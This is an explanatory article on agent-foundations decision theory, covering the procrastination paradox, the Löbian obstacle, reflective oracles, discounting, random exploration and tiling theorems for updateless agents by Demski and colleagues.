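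If T is instead ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't prove that its own proofs are correct, so the second step fails. The agent then has no proof that waiting is good enough, and it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle, which stops an agent from approving a harmless copy of itself, therefore also stops it from procrastinating. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back, and they leave open how to find a fully satisfying one.

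The obstacle helps here only because pressing is the default. A *Gödel machine*, Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself, carries on unchanged by default and makes a change only if it can prove that the change is strictly better. Suppose such a machine waits by default. To press, it would have to prove that waiting is worth less than 1, which means proving that it will never press later. But if it could prove this at one step, it could presumably prove it again at the next step and would press then, so the first proof would have been wrong. A machine that proves only true things therefore never finds the proof and never presses, which makes waiting worth 0, though the machine can't prove this.

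The descending ladder of theories avoids both problems for a while. If the first agent reasons in T₇, at most seven agents wait. The eighth reasons in T₀ and can't trust its successor, so it has to press the button. The argument for waiting is sound here because the chain of reasons ends with an agent that acts.

An endless chain needs an endless sequence of theories, each of which trusts the next. In a note on a 2013 research workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong. If every theory in such a sequence extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. The "numbers" in a nonstandard model include extra ones larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). A theory with only such models may be free of contradiction, but some of what it proves is false of the ordinary numbers. For example,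 it could prove that someone presses the button at some step n when the only such n is an extra number, which no chain of agents ever reaches.

### An oracle that can be certain of a press that never comes

Agents that reason about probabilities can get into the same position without any proofs. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies programs that can query an imaginary device, called an oracle, about other programs that query the same oracle. A program can query whether program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. A *reflective oracle* always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

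Without this last rule, no such oracle could exist. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where random answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all such programs at once.

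An agent can use this oracle to maximize expected utility even when its environment contains other agents doing the same. Let u(a) and u(b) be the utilities of two actions, each between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + u(a) − u(b))/2 and asks the oracle whether the program's overall probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2. The answer shows which action has the higher expected utility. If the two are tied, the oracle may pick either.

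In the button problem, let aᵢ be the probability that agent i presses, and let bᵢ be the probability that the oracle's answers imply for "agent i or a later agent presses". A program that tried to work out bᵢ by running all the later agents would never finish if none of them pressed. It has to ask the oracle about the next such program instead, so the only requirement on these probabilities is that

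bᵢ = 1 − (1 − aᵢ)(1 − bᵢ₊₁).

Agent i must press if bᵢ₊₁ is less than 1, because waiting is then worse than pressing. If bᵢ₊₁ equals 1, the agent may press or wait.

Suppose some bᵢ were less than 1. By the equation, bᵢ₊₁ would be less than 1 too, so agent i would press. But then bᵢ would be 1, a contradiction. So every bᵢ is 1, and every agent is free to wait. If they all wait, each aᵢ is 0 and the equation still holds, because it reduces to bᵢ = bᵢ₊₁. The oracle's answers then imply that a press is certain, although nobody ever presses. It would be just as consistent for agent 7 to press, or for every agent to press, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not single out any of these outcomes.

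The tiling proof for maximizers has the same gap. Its assumptions relate the agent's present expectations to its later ones, but don't require any of them to match what finally happens. Suppose every maximizer in a chain is certain that a later one will press the button, and all of them wait. Each one's expectations agree with the next one's, and no option looks better than waiting. In theory, the chain keeps its goal and decision rule forever but never achieves the goal.

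### Making the distant future matter less

One proposed remedy is to require utility to be continuous, so that sufficiently late actions can change it only slightly. The theorem on trust over k steps already assumed this. A utility function that is 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because even after a million waits it can still turn out to be either.

Discounting shows how the remedy works. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 to the agent that does it, but each step of delay multiplies that value by 0.99. Waiting is then worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses at once. A chain of agents also can't sustain a false value by each relying on the next. If nobody presses, the value of the unpressed button at each step must be 0.99 times its value at the next. A value of 0.5 now would grow at every step and exceed 1, the maximum possible, after 69 steps.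 Any positive value would eventually exceed 1 in the same way, so the value must be 0 if nobody ever presses.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give a more general result for agents with reflective oracles. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount weights have a finite sum, an optimal strategy exists. An agent with a reflective oracle can also compute one if it can use the oracle to estimate its environment's probabilities and can estimate the total weight remaining after each step. It estimates an action's value by planning up to some step T and ignoring later rewards, which can add no more than the weight remaining after T. It can make this error arbitrarily small by planning further ahead. Wyeth and colleagues also show that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*,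 meaning that an ordinary program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities, although it can't determine how close they are.

Discounting also helps proof-based agents. Fallenstein and Soares use an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory trusts the next about a limited class of statements. Statements in this class have the form "for every time ℓ, something holds", where a finite calculation can check each case. An example is "for every time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ". "Someone eventually presses the button" is outside this class because it means that some suitable time exists, and no amount of waiting can refute it.

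With discounted utility, a comparison between an action and the fallback can take the permitted form. Let A(T) be the discounted utility that the action earns up to time T, let F(T) be the same for the fallback, and let R(T) be the total discount weight after T. The action is at least as good as the fallback if and only if

A(T) + R(T) ≥ F(T′) for all T and T′.

Each theory can therefore trust the next about such comparisons, and the agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. This works because the agent now relies on claims that a finite calculation could disprove if they were false.

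Some readers doubt that the paradox needs a remedy, because nobody can pass a task along forever in a finite universe, and if the chain has a last agent, that agent has to press the button. The usual reply is that people see at once, even in the infinite case, that someone has to press it. A theory of reasoning that doesn't account for this leaves out something about how people reason, and it may go wrong elsewhere too.

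Continuity also implies that a wonderful civilization that lasts until some distant time and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever, because events after that time hardly matter. The remedy doesn't apply to anyone who rejects this conclusion, since their utility function isn't continuous. Discounting doesn't always make utility continuous. If the reward for pressing doubled with each step of delay, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would still have a reason to wait.

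### When every delay is an improvement

In a second version of the paradox, the agent wants to press as late as possible. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes an early example from the philosopher John Pollock, who in 1983 imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine that improves forever and asked when to drink it.

Suppose that pressing the button for the first time at step T is worth 1 − 1/T, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9, and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. The *supremum*, the smallest number that no policy exceeds, is 1, but no policy reaches it. An expected-utility maximizer is supposed to choose a policy from the argmax, the set of best policies, but here that set is empty. If the agent waits whenever some later press would be better, it waits forever and gets 0.

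In this version, an agent can know exactly what each policy is worth and still have no best one to choose. The problem arises without any false belief, whereas in the first version the agents wrongly believed that someone would press the button.

There is again no optimum because the utility function is discontinuous. With two actions per step, a continuous utility function always has a maximum over the infinite sequences of actions. The utility function here jumps from nearly 1 for a very late press to 0 for no press. If never pressing were worth 1, the function would be continuous, and waiting forever would be optimal. Discounting also produces an optimum. If each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.99, the best times to press are steps 10 and 11, which tie at about 0.82. But an agent with this discount no longer wants to press as late as possible, so its preferences have changed.

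A less drastic remedy is for the agent to press once waiting longer could gain no more than some small margin. With a margin of 0.01, it presses at step 100. The choice of margin is arbitrary, and a smaller one always gives the agent more utility.

### Random presses

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* mentions this second version as a problem its author had yet to analyse. The post also discusses exploration steps, which change the problem because an agent that always chooses to wait may press the button by accident.

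Let pₜ < 1 be the probability of a random press at step t, independent of earlier steps. If no random press occurs, the agent does what it has chosen. The agent observes only the step number and whether the button is still unpressed. Every deterministic policy therefore amounts to either "press at step n, unless a random press comes first" or "always wait".

Suppose first that pₜ = 1/(t + 1). The chance that no random press occurs in the first n steps is

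1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

which tends to zero. An agent that always waits is therefore certain to press eventually. Its first press comes at step t with probability 1/t × 1/(t + 1), so its expected utility is

Σ (1 − 1/t) × 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1 − Σ 1/(t²(t + 1)).

Each term 1/(t²(t + 1)) equals 1/t² − 1/t + 1/(t + 1). The 1/t² terms add up to π²/6 and the remaining terms to −1, so the expected utility is 2 − π²/6, or about 0.36.

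No policy does better than always waiting, even though waiting ruined the agent without random presses. Suppose the agent plans to press deliberately at step n. If it reaches that step without a random press and waits instead, a random press will still come with probability 1, at step n or later, so the agent loses nothing by waiting and almost certainly gains.

If instead pₜ = 1/(t + 1)², the chance of no random press in the first n steps is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which tends to 1/2. An agent that always waits therefore has a 1/2 chance of never pressing. Its first press comes at step t with probability 1/(2t(t + 1)), exactly half the earlier figure, so always waiting is worth about 0.18. The agent does better to wait a long time and then press deliberately. As the planned step gets later, the value rises toward 0.18 + 0.5, or about 0.68, but no policy attains that limit.

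| Planned press | No random presses | pₜ = 1/(t + 1)² | pₜ = 1/(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| Step 10 | 0.900 | 0.625 | 0.350 |
| Step 100 | 0.990 | 0.673 | 0.355 |
| Step 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.677 | 0.355 |
| Never | 0 | 0.178 | 0.355 |

The values in each column rise as the planned press moves later. In the first two columns, they drop sharply if the agent plans to always wait. In the last column, always waiting is worth about half a millionth more than planning to press at step 1,000.

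For this utility function, an optimal policy exists exactly when the press probabilities add up to infinity. If they do, a random press is certain by the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, however late it is, and always waiting is then optimal for the reason already given.

If the sum is finite, every policy falls short of the supremum:

- *Pressing at step n* is worse than pressing at step n + 1. Let S be the chance that no random press occurs in the first n steps, which is positive. If none occurs, the delay raises utility from 1 − 1/n to 1 − 1/(n + 1), so it adds S/(n(n + 1)) to expected utility.
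- *Always waiting* is worse than pressing at some late enough step. An agent that reaches step n with the button unpressed will press at random from then on with a probability of at most pₙ + pₙ₊₁ + …, which tends to zero as n grows. Pressing at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, which tends to 1.

A policy that chooses among these at random is worth an average of their values, so it falls short as well.

The condition that pₜ is less than 1 is needed because a random press that was certain at step 50 would act as a deadline, and the best policy would be to wait for it. When an exploration step picks between pressing and waiting by a coin toss, pₜ is half the exploration rate, and a deliberate press sometimes fails, so the agent has to try again. As long as the exploration rate is always below 1, an optimum still exists exactly when the harmonic-sum condition holds.

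Even the best plan can have a low expected value. The agent with pₜ = 1/(t + 1) presses at random at step 1 half the time and gets nothing. With the rarer random presses, a deliberate press at step 2 is worth more than the first agent's best plan. Without random presses, a planned press at step 100 is worth 0.99.

### Putting off the accident

So far the agent couldn't alter the press probabilities. If it can choose a successor with a different exploration schedule, the paradox comes back.

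Suppose the agent always waits and inherits the schedule p₁, p₂, p₃, …. It could switch to 0, p₁, p₂, …, which delays the same random presses by one step. If the old schedule would produce a press at step T, the new one produces it at step T + 1, and the utility rises from 1 − 1/T to 1 − 1/(T + 1). The switch therefore raises expected utility for every schedule that has any chance of producing a press. A schedule with no such chance has expected utility 0, so no schedule is best.

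The harmonic-sum condition doesn't prevent this, because removing or postponing finitely many exploration steps leaves an infinite sum infinite. If the agent keeps pₜ = 1/(t + 1) but cancels the random presses in the first nine steps, its expected utility rises from 0.36 to about 0.95. Cancelling those in the first 99 steps raises it to about 0.995, and by cancelling more, the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes. But if each agent in the chain postpones the next random press before it can happen, none ever happens, even though each agent's schedule would make a press certain if its successors followed it.

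Smaller changes have a similar effect. Suppose the first agent follows pₜ = 1/(t + 1), and after each step the agent in charge halves all the remaining probabilities. The halved probabilities still have an infinite sum, so each agent still expects that the button will certainly be pressed if its successors leave the schedule alone. The press will tend to come later, so the change looks like an improvement. But the probabilities the agents actually use are 1/2, 1/6, 1/16, 1/40 and so on, which have a finite sum. If no agent chooses to press the button, there is about a 37% chance that it stays unpressed forever.

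An agent that foresaw these changes would not value the schedule as if it would last. It would then have a reason to press deliberately, or to choose a successor that can't change the schedule. But it still couldn't find a best step at which to press or a best fixed schedule, because delaying by one more step would always be better.

### What random presses do for the proof-based agent

In the first version of the paradox, a press is worth 1 whenever it happens. If pₜ = 1/(t + 1) and no agent can change the schedule, an endless run of waits has probability 0, so waiting is also worth 1, whatever the later agents choose. A proof-based agent can show this by multiplying out the probabilities, as above. It doesn't need to assume that its successors' proofs are correct, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. An agent that required a proof of a press in every possible run would still have to press,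 because an endless run of waits is still logically possible.

The faulty argument for waiting, however, does not depend on the random presses, so it still goes through when they are too rare. With pₜ = 1/(t + 1)², an agent whose theory trusts its own proofs can still conclude that waiting is as good as pressing. If every agent accepts this conclusion, waiting is worth only 1/2. A reflective oracle's answers can also imply that a press is certain when its true probability is 1/2. Random presses at the harmonic rate make the conclusion true, but the argument for it is still faulty.

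Random actions also help only with tasks that a single random action can complete. If the task takes two presses in a row, like opening the door in the earlier example, and every agent leaves it to the next agent, random presses with pₜ = 1/(t + 1) have at least an even chance of never completing it.

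## Updateless agents with no reason to modify themselves

The maximizers discussed so far judge each step by their current beliefs, which change as they learn. Such an agent can have a reason to rewrite itself even if it never explores, because it may foresee that learning something will make it unwilling to do what it now wants to commit to. The stranded traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker faces this problem. Demski and colleagues study agents that avoid this conflict between earlier and later selves, and prove several tiling theorems about such agents. They call these theorems mathematical sketches.

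### Counterfactual mugging

In *counterfactual mugging*, a being called Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid had the coin landed heads. The agent knows all this in advance.

An agent that sees heads and updates on it refuses to pay, because paying costs $10 and gains it nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an agent that could rewrite itself before the toss would become a program that pays. This is true of both causal and evidential agents, so neither decision rule tiles here.

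*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), removes the conflict. The agent still sees how the coin landed, but it scores its options by its *prior*, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Under those probabilities, paying is the best response to "heads, and Omega wants $10".

A forum post, *pitfalls of building udt agents*, argues informally that UDT tiles because an updateless agent already honours every commitment it would have wanted to make, so it doesn't need to modify itself. The post also covers the case where Omega keeps coming back for another $10 on the same toss. If the agent expected n demands from the start, and the reward depends on meeting all of them, paying is worth 50 − 5n dollars, so the agent should pay if n is at most nine. If its prior treated a second demand as almost impossible, the prior gives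 it little guidance.

### One response at a time or the whole policy

A policy here assigns an action to each possible observation, and an observation includes everything the agent remembers. Let π* be the agent's own policy, u its utility, and E an expectation calculated from the prior. Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each observation o separately:

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E[u | π*(o) = a].

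A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π with the highest E[u | π* = π].

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can lead to different choices when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a green or a red button. An experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second try, and asks it to press again. It gets $10 for two green presses, $5 for two red presses and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies and presses green both times. A UDT 1.0 agent has to guess what it does on the other try. If it is 80% sure that the other press is red, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. If it reasons the same way on both tries, it ends up with $5. This happens only because the agent can tell the tries apart; if they looked identical, one choice would determine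 both presses, and the UDT 1.0 agent would press green.

### Stand-ins and effective policies

In the chain model, an agent chooses the program that will act next. Demski and colleagues instead let some actions change the agent's responses to particular observations. For example, one action might be to press green and rewire oneself to press green on the second try.

Each self-modifying action has a *stand-in*, an ordinary action that looks identical from the outside. If a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, the stand-in is to pretend convincingly to use the iron.

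With stand-ins, one can convert any policy π into one that behaves the same way without modifying anything. One replaces a self-modifying action with its stand-in, writes into the policy the responses that the action would have forced, and repeats this until no self-modifying actions remain. The result is the *effective policy*, eff(π). For example, suppose a policy is to press green and rewire on the first try, and to press red on the second. Because the rewiring overrides the red press, the effective policy is to press green while pretending to rewire, and then to press green again.

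Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends in a single result. This excludes endless loops of modifications and cases where the outcome depends on the order in which modifications take effect. They also assume that every modification is certain to work.

### A short proof for UDT 1.1

UDT 1.1 tiles under one assumption, *policy fairness*, which requires two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. An environment may penalize an agent for walking east, because it could walk another way, but not for running on one kind of processor instead of another. Counterfactual mugging is fair in this sense, since the payment depends on what the agent would do and not on how it decides. (In the 2018 proof, fairness instead meant that learning its own action gave a maximizer no bad news about that action.)

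Let π be any self-modifying policy.

1. Because eff(π) contains no self-modifying actions, converting it again changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
2. By policy fairness, E[u | π* = π] = E[u | π* = eff(π)].
3. For every self-modifying policy there is therefore an equally good policy without self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses every response in advance, in a single decision, so the agent has no later decisions to trust. A powerful agent also could not work this way. With 30 possible observations and two actions for each, UDT 1.1 has to compare about a billion policies, while UDT 1.0 needs only 60 evaluations. A realistic agent also thinks further when it meets a new situation, and by the Vingean principle a tiling result should allow for that.

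### Assuming that the agent coordinates with itself

UDT 1.0 fits the Vingean principle better, because it chooses each response while uncertain about the others. But in the game with two tries, an agent that expects to press red on the second try has good reason to modify itself. Any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases.

Theorem 2 does so by assuming *policy coordination*. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its responses, judged separately, must be at least as good as the agent's response to the same observation. The agent that presses red twice violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is worth 10 overall and pressing red twice is worth 5, but judged separately, a green press is worth 2 and a red press is worth 4.

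Suppose policy fairness and policy coordination both hold, and the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation. Fairness implies that its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy. Coordination then implies that the effective policy's response at that observation is at least as good as the self-modifying action. But that response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the strict preference.

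The proof is valid but explains little. As Demski and colleagues put it, the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. They wanted the agent to conclude that its decisions are good by reasoning about how it makes them.

### Theorem 3

The third theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 from five narrower assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification.* A self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to some other observation. The response it forces cannot itself be self-modifying.
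- *Fine-grained fairness.* A self-modifying action is worth the same as its stand-in, on the supposition that the agent gives the forced response anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* Consider the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent must expect at least as much from "my second response is whatever belongs to the best pair" as from the best pair itself, even if it hasn't worked out which response that is.
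- *Action coordination.* The agent is certain that its best response to the second observation, judged separately, is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The agent is certain that whatever it does is the output of UDT 1.0. It need not know what the output is.

Let m be a self-modifying action available at observation o, let m̂ be its stand-in, and let f be the response that m forces at observation o′. Let a range over ordinary actions at o and a′ over responses to o′, and let V(a, a′) = E[u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = a′].

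1. By fine-grained fairness, E[u | π*(o) = m] = V(m̂, f).
2. This is at most the largest V(a, f), because m̂ is one of the ordinary actions.
3. That is at most the largest V(a, a′), because f is one of the possible responses to o′.
4. By faith in joint argmax, that is at most the largest value of E[u | π*(o) = a and π*(o′) = the response to o′ in the best pair].
5. By action coordination, one can replace "the response to o′ in the best pair" with "the best response to o′, judged separately" without changing the value.
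6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will give the best response to o′, judged separately. That condition therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the largest E[u | π*(o) = a].

The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The first three lines concern particular actions, and the next two replace the action at o′ with a description of it. The agent can follow the argument without knowing what it will do at o′, as the Vingean principle requires.

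### Two tries and two buttons

In the game with two tries, V has four values.

| | Green on second try | Red on second try |
|---|---|---|
| Green on first try | 10 | 0 |
| Red on first try | 0 | 5 |

The modification "press green now and rewire yourself to press red next time" is foolish and worth 0. If the second press is red, the best first press is also red, which is worth 5, so line 2 gives 5. The best pair of presses is worth 10, so line 3 gives 10. If the agent is certain that it will press green on the second try, the remaining lines also give 10. The sensible modification, which forces a green press, is worth 10 from the start, so the agent is indifferent between making it and just pressing green.

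The next table shows what happens to the sensible modification when one of the assumptions fails.

| What the agent expects of its second press | Best value without rewiring | Value of rewiring to green | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly green | 10 | 10 | none |
| 90% green, because it hasn't worked out which press is best | 9 | 10 | faith in joint argmax |
| 80% red, because it expects to press red on the first try too | 4 | 10 | action coordination |
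| 90% green, because it explores one time in five by tossing a coin | 9 | 10 | knowledge of the decision procedure |

An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, needed a stronger form of coordination. The agent had to be certain that learning one of its responses would never change which response was best elsewhere. This condition always fails in the game, because red is the best press if the other press is red. Action coordination can hold in the game if the agent gives the other press more than a one-in-three chance of being green.

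### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax a rather strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but its estimate of that action's value has to be as high as if it did. They say this almost violates the Vingean principle. In the table, the agent rewires itself with even a 10% doubt about the result of its own calculation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* later weakened the assumption for agents that learn.

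The assumption is also one-sided, since it excludes agents that underestimate their later choices but not agents that overestimate them. Some of the agents that tile under Theorem 3 are therefore merely overconfident.

Another weakness is that the proof uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, so the agent's probability distribution has to describe itself. The probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues can handle such self-reference, but no program can compute it. Demski and colleagues therefore expect that a theorem built on that logic would still be somewhat unrealistic.

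Fine-grained fairness is also a substantial assumption for an agent that treats its choices as evidence. Suppose the two players from the earlier example think alike today but will have grown apart by tomorrow, when they play. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If one player rewires herself today to cooperate, the other is 90% likely to do the same, so rewiring is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If she leaves the choice until tomorrow, it gives her no evidence about the other player, who cooperates one time in four. Cooperating is then worth 0.75 and defecting is worth 2. She therefore prefers to rewire herself, even though she could cooperate tomorrow without doing so. Fine-grained fairness excludes this case by requiring the 2.7 and the 0.75 to be equal.

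### Changing one response

Most modifications that matter for self-improvement change many responses. For example, an agent that replaces itself with a faster program changes its response to nearly every observation and can't list the new responses beforehand. The theorem covers only a single forced response that the agent can name. Demski and colleagues call these restrictions severe, but think it should be possible to relax them considerably.

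But they expect some limits to remain for agents that learn. A permanent modification changes infinitely many responses, either directly or through an endless series of further modifications. At any finite time, the agent has seen only some of the consequences, so it can't learn from experience how good the modification is.

### Where exploration enters

Knowledge of the decision procedure requires the agent to be certain that it maximizes. An agent that explores may fully know its own program, but it then knows that it sometimes doesn't maximize. The last line of the proof therefore fails, as the first line of the 2018 proof did.

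The error again equals the exploration rate times the average loss from a random response. In the game, the rate is 0.2 and a random press loses 5 on average, since half of these presses are red and lose 10. The product is 1, which is the difference between 9 and 10 in the table. An updateless agent therefore has the same reason to remove its future exploration as any other maximizer.

Without exploration, the 0/0 problem returns. The proof compares E[u | π*(o) = a] for every available action. If an agent that knows its decision procedure works out which action is best, it becomes certain that it will take that action, so the other actions have probability zero and their conditional expectations are undefined. Demski and colleagues note that "I do a" is neither a contradiction nor a tautology as long as the agent doesn't yet know the details of its own policy. The theorem thus applies to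 an agent that knows its decision rule but hasn't finished applying it.

The theorem also does not require the prior to be accurate. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that two green presses pay only $3. It presses red twice, gets the $5 it expected, and has no reason to modify itself. All five assumptions can hold, and the agent can keep its decision rule forever without discovering that two green presses pay $10.

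Demski and colleagues use stand-ins only to make comparisons in their proofs, but stand-ins would also help an agent explore. If the agent picks at random only from ordinary actions, including stand-ins, no exploration step can rewrite its goal. It can still test a modification by pretending to make it and later responding as the modification would have forced it to. By fine-grained fairness, this trial has the same expected utility as the modification.

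This may take two exploration steps in the same run, one for the pretence and one for the forced response. If the two steps must be consecutive, an exploration rate of 1/t is too low, as it is for the door that opens only after two red presses. To test a permanent modification this way, the agent would have to keep up the pretence forever.

### What a better theorem would need

Theorem 3 takes the prior as given, but for an agent with limited computing power it matters which beliefs count as the prior. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. An agent that let those beliefs govern all its later actions would behave more or less arbitrarily.

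Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when an updateless agent should use what it has learned. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch demonstration tosses before the real one. Suppose that when the coin lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same demonstrations. If h is the probability of heads given the demonstrations, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, h is 11/12, so the agent should refuse.

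Suppose instead that on tails Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the demonstrations it might have seen. The agent should then pay even after ten heads, because its willingness to pay in this case raises its expected reward in all the others. In both versions, a UDT 1.1 agent uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. More generally, an updateless agent acts as if it had updated on an observation whenever its response to that observation has a negligible effect on how likely the other observations are and on how well it does after them.

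The hope is that an agent with a bad prior could treat the results of its own calculations in the same way. But it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. Demski and colleagues propose counting the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. A logical inductor can't do this as it stands, because it assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence listing all these probabilities is far too long to be one of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that can handle such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions, such as requiring the expectation of a sum to equal the sum of the expectations, would make a version of UDT 1.0 possible, but they have no tiling theorem for it yet.

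In a 2025 follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, Demski drops the separate class of self-modifying actions, whose effects were known and certain. The agent now assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation, which is closer to the earlier Mars rover example. He considers the paper an incremental improvement.

In *Abram Demski*, a page for prospective research fellows, Demski says he now puts less weight on perfecting decision theory and wants to model something closer to what happens in leading AI laboratories. He uses two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and asks when one should trust the other. Both update on what they learn, and an agent that chose actions by such beliefs would refuse to pay Omega after seeing heads. A theorem about such agents would therefore have to exclude problems like counterfactual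 mugging.

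## Tiling with a commitment to explore

Random actions break the 2018 tiling proof, and the 2025 theorem about updateless agents assumes there are none. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a manuscript online by June 2026, assumes exploration instead. According to its main theorem, if an updateless agent commits to trying everything, its preference for modifying itself tends to zero on average.

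The manuscript names no author. The site that hosts it belongs to Ed, a mathematics PhD student who lists a paper on cyclic ablation among his projects. Eduard Kapelko alone wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025), so he probably wrote the manuscript too, though neither page confirms this. There is no sign that the manuscript was peer reviewed, so its theorems are best treated as claims.

The manuscript aims to weaken *faith in joint argmax*, the assumption that an agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. The agent in the manuscript has to learn from repeated experience how good its later choice will be.

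### Hypotheses that make promises

The model of learning comes from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). In each round, an agent picks one of finitely many options and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The model doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent also gives its own estimate of the reward it is about to get. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

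- *No overestimation.* The average amount by which its estimates exceed its rewards tends to zero or below.
- *Coverage.* If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, and over these tests the sum of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

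For example, suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 1/2 or a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know which option its program chooses. But whichever it chose, the other would pay more, so no such agent can choose the better option.

A BRIA can handle this case. The hypothesis "take the sure option and get 1/2" always yields the reward it predicts, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also reach 1/2. The gamble yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes the sure option tends to one.

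Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The winner determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n, so that one with a bad record can eventually afford another test. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which in this example is at most 24 over a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round.

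A BRIA considers only the current round's reward, even if its choice affects later rounds. To cover every hypothesis that can be computed within some time limit, it needs slightly more time than that limit.

### Errors that add up

The proof of the 2025 theorem uses faith in joint argmax once, in a chain of equalities and inequalities. If the agent undervalues its unknown later choice by ε, that step is off by ε, and the other steps do not increase the error. A self-modifying action can then be better than the best ordinary action by at most ε.

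In the earlier game with two tries, two green presses were worth 10 and two red presses were worth 5. The agent with a 10% doubt about its own calculation expected 9 without rewiring and 10 with it, so it preferred rewiring by 1, which is also the value of ε here.

Doubts about the proof's other assumptions about the agent also add up. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and the agent replaces one description of its later response with another. If the agent thinks that, given either description is true, there is a 1% chance the other is false, the replacement changes expected utility by at most 0.02.

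An error that never shrinks would leave the agent with a lasting reason to modify itself, so in the manuscript the agent faces the same decision over many rounds. In each round, it chooses a pair of responses, one to each of two observations. Let w be a pair's true average reward, and let v be the highest w of any pair. The agent's *regret* in a round is v minus the w of the pair it chose.

For each pair, there is a hypothesis that recommends it and promises slightly less than w. Following the hypothesis for the best pair yields at least the promised reward on average, so a BRIA can't reject that hypothesis forever. The BRIA's estimates and average reward must therefore both approach v, so its average regret tends to zero.

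If the best pair beats every worse pair by at least some gap, the agent must also choose worse pairs less and less often. In the game the gap is 5, so an agent with an average regret of 0.01 chooses a worse pair in at most one round in 500.

### Tiling without a commitment to explore

Low regret doesn't guarantee that the agent values its responses correctly when it considers them one at a time. One branch of the manuscript deals with this by assuming that the agent's response to one observation gives it no evidence about its response to the other, and that one response is best whatever the other response is.

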